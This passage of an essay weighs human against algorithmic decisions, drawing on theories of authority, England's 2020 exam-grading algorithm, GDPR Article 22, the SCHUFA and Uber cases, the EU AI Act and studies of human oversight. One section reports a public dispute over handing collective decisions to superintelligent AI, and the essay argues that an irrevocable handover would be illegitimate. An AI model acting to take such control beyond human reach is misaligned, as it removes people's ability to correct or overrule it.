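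A program can't apologise or lose its job, but a department head can answer for its decisions, just as she answers for those of hundreds of caseworkers whose files she never sees. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) finds that none of the justifications he considers, including accuracy, participation and reason-giving, supports a general right to have a person decide. He would usually prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. That would do more for the 20 detainees, as long as they also had someone to appeal to.

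The alternative to an algorithm may also be a long wait. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, describes access to justice around the world as dire. Someone who can't afford a lawyer and waits two years for a hearing gets little individual attention from a human judge.

### Knowing better and being in charge

Even if everyone agreed that the algorithm predicted better than the judges, that wouldn't by itself give the company that built it the right to decide who goes to jail. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy.

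Estlund uses "authority" to mean the moral power to require people to do things. If knowledge were enough for authority, believers in the true religion, whichever it is, would be entitled to rule everyone else, including people who reasonably doubt it. He concludes that an expert's claim to rule must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view, a category that excludes crazy and vicious views but includes many mistaken ones. He thinks hardly any claim to know best in politics would pass this test.

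Accuracy still matters in his theory. A jailer shouldn't free a prisoner just because he thinks the jury got it wrong, so a verdict has moral force even when it is mistaken. But it wouldn't have that force if the court had decided by tossing a coin. The trial has to be reasonably good at finding the truth, though it needn't be the most accurate method possible.

In bail decisions, neither the algorithm's better record nor the judge's humanity is enough to confer authority. The judge has authority because a recognised procedure gave it to her, and a legislature could use a similar procedure to give the decision to an algorithm. Reasonable people may also find it easier to accept a claim to expertise about missed hearings, which anyone can check, than one about justice. And if most judges really do worse than chance, as the bail study suggested, their part of the procedure fails the coin-toss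 test.

In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan objects that "because I know best" is a better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". Estlund clarifies in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that he thinks there can be legitimate bosses, but not if their only qualification is knowing best.

Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses a stronger reply from the philosopher Jason Brennan. He claims that incompetence can take away someone's right to rule, not that competence gives anyone that right, because people shouldn't have to live under the decisions of someone who decides badly. He applies this to voters, but it seems more convincing for officials, because nobody has to appoint them. A defendant could object to a judge with a terrible record without knowing who should decide the case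 instead.

### England's 2020 school grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. The exams regulator, Ofqual, designed a procedure for grading students without them. *Information Law and Automated Governance* (Sales, 2023) calls it perhaps the best-known algorithmic tool that British public services have used. The most controversial grades were for A levels, the exams that 18-year-olds take and universities use to choose students.

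Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out the method. In simplified form, it was:

1. For each subject, teachers gave every student the grade they thought the student would most likely have got, and ranked the students within each grade.
2. Exam boards worked out what share of the school's students had got each grade in that subject in recent years, three years in the case of A levels.
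3. They adjusted those shares if this year's students had better or worse earlier exam results than previous ones.
4. They gave out the resulting grades in rank order, starting with the top student.

The adjustment in the third step was

predicted share at a grade or above = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the school's past share. Based on the national pattern, q is the share expected from the earlier results of this year's students, and p is the share expected from previous students' results. The proportion of students whose earlier results the boards had is r. If c is 19%, q is 25%, p is 20% and r is 0.9, the prediction is 23.5%.

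The table applies Ofqual's example of a school's past results to an invented class of 30 whose earlier results match those of previous students.

| Grade | Past students (89) | Teachers' grades for this class | Grades after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| A | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 21 | 9 | 7 |
| C | 28 | 8 | 9 |
| D | 13 | 3 | 5 |
| E | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| U (fail) | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The student ranked tenth drops from an A to a B. The teachers expected a D for the student ranked last, but that student fails because about one student in 22 failed at this school in the past. Except in small classes, the teachers' grades had almost no effect on the result. Their rankings determined which student got which of the available grades.

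Small classes were an exception because there were too few past cases. The boards measured size with an average that is low if either this year's class or the past record is small:

n = 1 / (0.5 / entries this year + 0.5 / past entries)

If n was below 5, or the school had no past entries, the boards used the teachers' grades. If n was above 15, they used only the statistical prediction. In between, they mixed the two, giving the teachers' grades a weight of (15 − n) / 10. For a class of 8 at a school with 24 past entries, n is 12, so the teachers' grades counted for 30%. Based on 2019 figures, about 5% of A-level entries would have kept the teachers' grades in full, and roughly another 15% would have got a mixture.

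This was a sensible response to sparse data, but it favoured small classes, because teachers' grades tended to be generous. Ofqual considered marking larger classes down to keep the national total steady, but decided this would be unfair to the students in them. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, so many people saw the exception as a favour to richer families. However, Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the adjustments themselves were similar in size across social groups, with better-off students losing more at the top grades and worse-off students more at the lower ones.

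### Why accuracy did not settle the dispute

Earlier research suggested that teachers' estimates were right about half the time, too high a third of the time and too low a sixth of the time. Teachers were better at ranking, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 between their estimates and the real grades. In 2020 their A-level grades were almost certainly too high overall. They would have raised the share of results at B or above from 51.1% to 65%, and the share at A* from 7.7% to 13.9%.

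Ofqual tested the algorithm on 2019 results. In schools with at least ten students in a subject, it got over 90% of students within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But being one grade out can lose someone a university place, and the test assumed that teachers would rank their students perfectly, which they don't. Real exams are also less precise than many people think. Ofqual found that the algorithm's chance of giving exactly the correct grade was broadly similar to the chance that an ordinary examiner's marking leads to the same grade as a senior examiner's.

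Nobody could check how accurate the teachers' or the algorithm's grades were for the students of 2020, because that summer's exams were cancelled. A bail court at least learns what released defendants do, but the exam results were missing for every student. Ofqual wrote "We will never know" about students who thought they would have done better in a real exam.

The results came out on 13 August. According to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*, the algorithm had lowered almost 40% of the teachers' assessments in England by at least one grade. Students protested, and four days later the government and Ofqual gave way. Each student's final grade was the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains.

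The trouble arose partly because Ofqual and the students cared about different kinds of accuracy. Ofqual wanted the national totals and each school's results to be about right, so that universities and employers could trust them, while each student wanted her own grade to be right. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would do on a good day. Some students have a bad day every year, so the predicted grades were too high overall, but no one could know which students would have had one. The algorithm brought the overall results down by lowering the grades of students ranked near the bottom of each grade.

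The algorithm also based students' grades partly on other people's results. If nobody at a school had got an A* in three years, its best student might have no chance of one, however good her work was. Better average accuracy doesn't answer this complaint about individual justice. In AOL's *Statistical models used to award exam results to be reviewed* (2020), Sharon Witherspoon of the Royal Statistical Society also blamed a lack of transparency for the distress of thousands of students. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Securing public confidence in algorithms* (2021) warned that the public might now turn against algorithms in government however "right" they were.

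But the teachers' grades had many of the same faults. Ofqual had told schools not to reveal them to students or parents, to protect teachers from pressure, so students couldn't question them before they counted. Some schools also graded more generously than others, so a student with a strict teacher could now lose a university place to a weaker student with a lenient teacher. The adjustment had been meant to prevent this.

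The protests therefore don't show that people want human judgement whatever the result. The new rule could only raise grades, so it would have been popular whoever had set the original grades. Ordinary exams are a better guide to what people will accept. Examiners follow a fixed marking scheme and often disagree about the right grade, yet most people accept the result, probably because it depends on what the student wrote. The algorithm lacked evidence of each student's own work, and a human grader without it would have had much the same problem.

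### What people find fair

In two experiments in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), people read about legal cases and rated how fair the procedure was. They rated human judges as fairer than AI judges, but the gap shrank if the AI judge held a hearing and made decisions that people could interpret. In some circumstances, they rated the AI judge as no less fair.

The gap seemed to come mainly from beliefs that a human judge would be more accurate and consider the case more thoroughly. Doubts about whether the AI judge would let people have their say, or understand their point of view, mattered less. This poses a problem for the arguments about individual justice and role-reversibility, because it suggests that many people prefer human judges because they think human judges are more accurate. If so, the preference might fade as they learn how accurate each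 kind of judge is.

Yalcin and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms*, ran two experiments with 1,822 people. Participants accepted that algorithmic judges would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted human judges more and were more willing to go to court if a human would judge the case. They trusted algorithms less in emotionally complicated cases than in simple or technically complicated ones.

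The participants were all imagining a case, so they may react differently from someone who has just lost custody of a child. The experiments also measure legitimacy in Abiri's sense, meaning what people accept. If everyone came to see AI judges as fair, that would remove a practical obstacle to using them, but it wouldn't show that their decisions were fair or that anyone had the right to appoint them.

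### Handing over collective decisions

Some decisions belong to everyone jointly, such as how much tax to raise or whether to go to war. In November 2026 leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand such power to superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than any person. Axios reported on 25 November, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand it over, and in many cases should. The article also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

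Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke up for keeping humans in charge. Neither named Anthropic, a competitor of both companies. Anthropic told Axios that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

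Amodei's distinction is reasonable, and close to Yao's between carrying out a task and choosing its purpose. But many tasks include choices about purposes. A system that only "completes the task" of allocating hospital beds has to weigh a young patient against an old one, and if nobody has told it how, it will in effect set the policy. Caputo suggests that people should make certain decisions themselves or closely supervise them, such as how much risk from AI is acceptable, and give clear instructions when they delegate the rest.

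The employees' reported view could rest on accuracy, since a superintelligent system might know better than any voter or minister which policies would work. Estlund would answer that this alone doesn't entitle it to be in charge. His theory leaves room for people to authorise it through a fair vote, much as legislatures let central banks set interest rates. But a legislature can take that power back. If people could no longer overrule the system, a single vote would bind everyone born afterwards, without their ever having had a say.

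## Legal rights to a human decision

Some countries give people a legal right to have a person involved in decisions about them. In 1978 France barred its courts from judging anyone's behaviour by automated processing alone. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea from this rule to a 1995 European directive and then to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since May 2018.

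Lawmakers could create a right to a human decision to improve accuracy, or for legitimacy, so that machines don't make the final decision about people. If human reviewers make decisions less accurate, the right fails at the first aim but may still achieve the second.

### Article 22

The GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly" affects them. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

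The word "solely" is the hardest part of the rule to apply. In guidelines from 2017, European regulators said that a company can't avoid the rule by having a clerk click "approve" on every result. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must be meaningfully involved. People still disagree about what counts as meaningful involvement. In 2020 Ofqual maintained that its grading procedure involved no automated decision-making, because teachers and exam board staff had taken part. The teachers had supplied the rankings but couldn't change the resulting grades.

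There are three exceptions. An organisation may let a machine decide if:

- this is necessary for a contract with the person;
- a law authorises it and protects the person's interests;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Sensitive data, including health data, has stricter rules. A hospital couldn't send the man with chest pain home based on a risk score alone unless he explicitly consented or a law allowed it for reasons of substantial public interest.

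The consent exception fits the argument that people may hand their own decisions to an algorithm, although consent means little if people who refuse can't get a loan. The contract exception has more to do with speed and cost than with accuracy or legitimacy.

Article 22's main rule seems to be about legitimacy. The legal guide *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects it with human dignity, describing it as protection against becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". The rule restricts a machine's decisions even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than a person would, whereas a rule meant only to ensure accuracy would restrict bad decisions whoever made them.

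In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers and for telling them too little about these decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022.

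Uber has since stopped the violations but has appealed against the fine. Uber replied that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. In Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the authority's deputy chair says a person should have reviewed the decisions first. On that view, fully automated suspensions would have been wrong even if every suspended driver had been cheating.

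A person who reviews the software's decisions at Uber works for the company. If she agrees with the software, the driver has had no more say than before. The rights to give his side and contest the decision give him more say than having a human reviewer does.

### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German company, scores people's creditworthiness by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender turned down a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

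The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, it was already clear that Article 22 covered refusals of credit and that SCHUFA's scoring was automatic, so the open question was whether the score was a decision.

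The CJEU wanted to avoid a situation in which nobody had to explain the score and was able to. If the bank counted as the only decision-maker, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Under the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies.

The legal status of a score now depends partly on how people use it, and their behaviour is hard to interpret. Suppose a bank's staff look at 1,000 applications with low scores and refuse 990. They may have followed the score blindly, or studied every file and agreed with it 990 times. The bank could encourage staff to override the score so that they look more independent. But if they overrode it as badly as most of the bail judges did, its lending decisions would get worse. The bank might not notice all of the damage, because it never learns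 whether the people it refused would have repaid.

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in another case that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. Rijo notes that a company can no longer refuse to answer just by claiming a trade secret, and has to put that claim to a regulator or court. Explanations can improve accuracy by helping people like OQ find wrong entries, and legitimacy by showing people that someone has to answer for the decision.

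### Changes in Europe and Britain

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text from the member states that appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks have to wait until the European Parliament agrees on its position, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

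On 5 February 2026, Britain replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now let machines make significant decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, unless the decisions use sensitive data. They must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, get human intervention and contest the result. The new law defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, much as European regulators had interpreted Article 22.

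A British lender can let software refuse a loan, as long as the applicant can ask for a person to review the refusal afterwards. This review may come too late for someone who needs the money within a week.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including many that employers, lenders and benefits offices use. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

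- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when something goes wrong;
- stay aware of the danger of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring the system safely to a stop.

When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

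These rules are mainly about accuracy and safety. They apply even when the system only advises a person, in which case Article 22 often doesn't cover the decision. But Article 14 doesn't give the people affected a right to a human decision. It also doesn't require anyone to show that the overseer improves decisions, even though she could have all five abilities and still override the system in the wrong cases.

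The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but dig.watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes a May 2026 agreement to delay them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Commission had argued that companies needed technical standards that weren't ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect in July.

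### Risk scores in American courts

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Its best-known case on the subject is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A commercial tool called COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't check the score because the method was secret, and that the score relied on data about groups and took his sex into account.

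The court upheld the sentence. It let judges consider such scores, but not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports containing a score to carry written warnings, for example that the method is secret and that the score identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. The trial judge had said he would have passed the same sentence without the score.

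Here the human judge is meant to correct the score's faults and treat Loomis as more than a member of a group. But the judge couldn't see how COMPAS worked either. Shirley Abrahamson, one of the supreme court's justices, wrote separately that the court's own lack of understanding of the tool had been a problem. If the score influenced the trial judge, he may not have known how much. According to a comment in the *Harvard Law Review* (2017), the warnings are unlikely to make judges sceptical enough, partly because they don't explain how serious the criticisms are.

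The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. That year, two other courts paid more attention to whether people could check an algorithm's results. A Kansas appeals court ruled that a man on probation should have been able to see the full risk assessment used to set the terms of his supervision. A federal judge in Texas let Houston teachers pursue a claim over algorithmic performance ratings they couldn't verify. Both rulings gave people a better chance of finding mistakes, without requiring that a human make the decision.

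### A right to a good machine decision

Huq's case against a general right to a human decision concerns decisions by the state. He argues that people can take part in a procedure, for example by submitting evidence, even if a machine makes the decision. And if algorithms give governments too much power, having an official approve each result won't take that power away. He tentatively concludes that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would be better justified.

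Calibration in the statistical sense would be too weak a standard, though, because a score that gives everybody the same risk can meet it. Huq has a broader standard in mind, but a law would have to spell it out by requiring that the algorithm can distinguish between people and isn't much less accurate for some groups than for others.

An individual would also struggle to enforce the right alone. A driver might find out whether a person looked at his case, but he can't tell from one suspension whether the software is well calibrated. A regulator would have to test the software on many cases, and even that may be impossible if earlier decisions prevented anyone from observing the outcomes.

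Kaminski and Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that people should have a right to challenge automated decisions. This would complement Huq's proposal, because an audit can find faults that affect thousands of people and a challenge can bring out a fact about one of them, such as a kidney donation. Defenders of role-reversible judgment would still object that neither gives a defendant a judge who could one day be in his place, though this may not matter to a defendant who mainly wants to avoid being jailed by mistake.

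### Oversight that reassures without correcting

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials can depart from the algorithm, and some require officials' involvement to be meaningful. He argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms seem safe. An agency can say that a person makes the final decision, and the company that sold the software can blame that person when something goes wrong.

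"Can't" is a little too strong, because child-welfare workers in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores, although in favourable conditions. But Green is right that lawmakers shouldn't assume such success. He would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency went ahead.

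An experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024), *Putting a Human in the Loop*, fits his warning. They asked 292 people online to choose between predictions from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. Some participants had to accept the prediction, while others could adjust it. Participants chose the algorithm about two-thirds of the time, and being able to adjust its predictions raised that share by 7 percentage points. But they were less likely to adjust the algorithm's least accurate predictions, and overall their involvement lowered accuracy.

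So the chance to intervene made people modestly more willing to use the algorithm, but it also made the results worse. The participants weren't deciding anything as serious as a prison sentence. They were also choosing between an algorithm and another person's prediction, so the experiment doesn't show whether oversight would persuade people who reject algorithms altogether to accept one.

Legal responsibility may lead people to override algorithms unnecessarily. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people who are responsible for a decision feel they should contribute something, and that approving every recommendation feels wrong to them even when it would be best. The article opposes removing people altogether and suggests deferral as one remedy.

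### What a reviewer would need

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding why that person is there. The purpose could be to correct mistakes, protect the dignity of those affected or take responsibility. A reviewer who is supposed to correct mistakes needs time, authority and extra facts.

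Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, quotes a warning that people often rubber-stamp decisions because they lack the "time, context or skills" to do otherwise. He adds that they may follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility. Reviewers therefore need to know that disagreeing with the computer won't automatically count against them. In Allegheny County, workers may have followed mistaken "mandatory" flags so often partly because they needed a supervisor's approval to override them.

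Under California's new rules, which apply from January 2027, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. European regulators plan to examine automated recruitment together in 2027. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* asks who is really deciding if a recruiter can reject someone with one click but rarely has a reason to disagree with the algorithm. Extra time wouldn't help that recruiter much if the file contained only information the algorithm had already used.

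Suppose a delivery company's software suspends 1,000 drivers for fraud, and 50 of them are innocent. A reviewer has 50 hours to check the suspensions. If she reads every file, she has three minutes for each and sees only the evidence the software used. If she then reverses 100 suspensions more or less at random, she will reinstate about 5 innocent drivers and 95 guilty ones.

Suppose she looks only at cases where the driver objects. If 100 drivers object, including 40 of the innocent ones, she has half an hour for each case. The drivers can also send her facts the software lacked, such as a photograph of a parcel that a customer claimed never arrived. She has a much better chance of finding the mistakes, but the innocent drivers lose income while they wait, and ten of them never object. They may not know that they can, or may not write English well enough to try. The company would also have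 to give her time to investigate a random sample of uncontested suspensions to find out how many such drivers it is missing.
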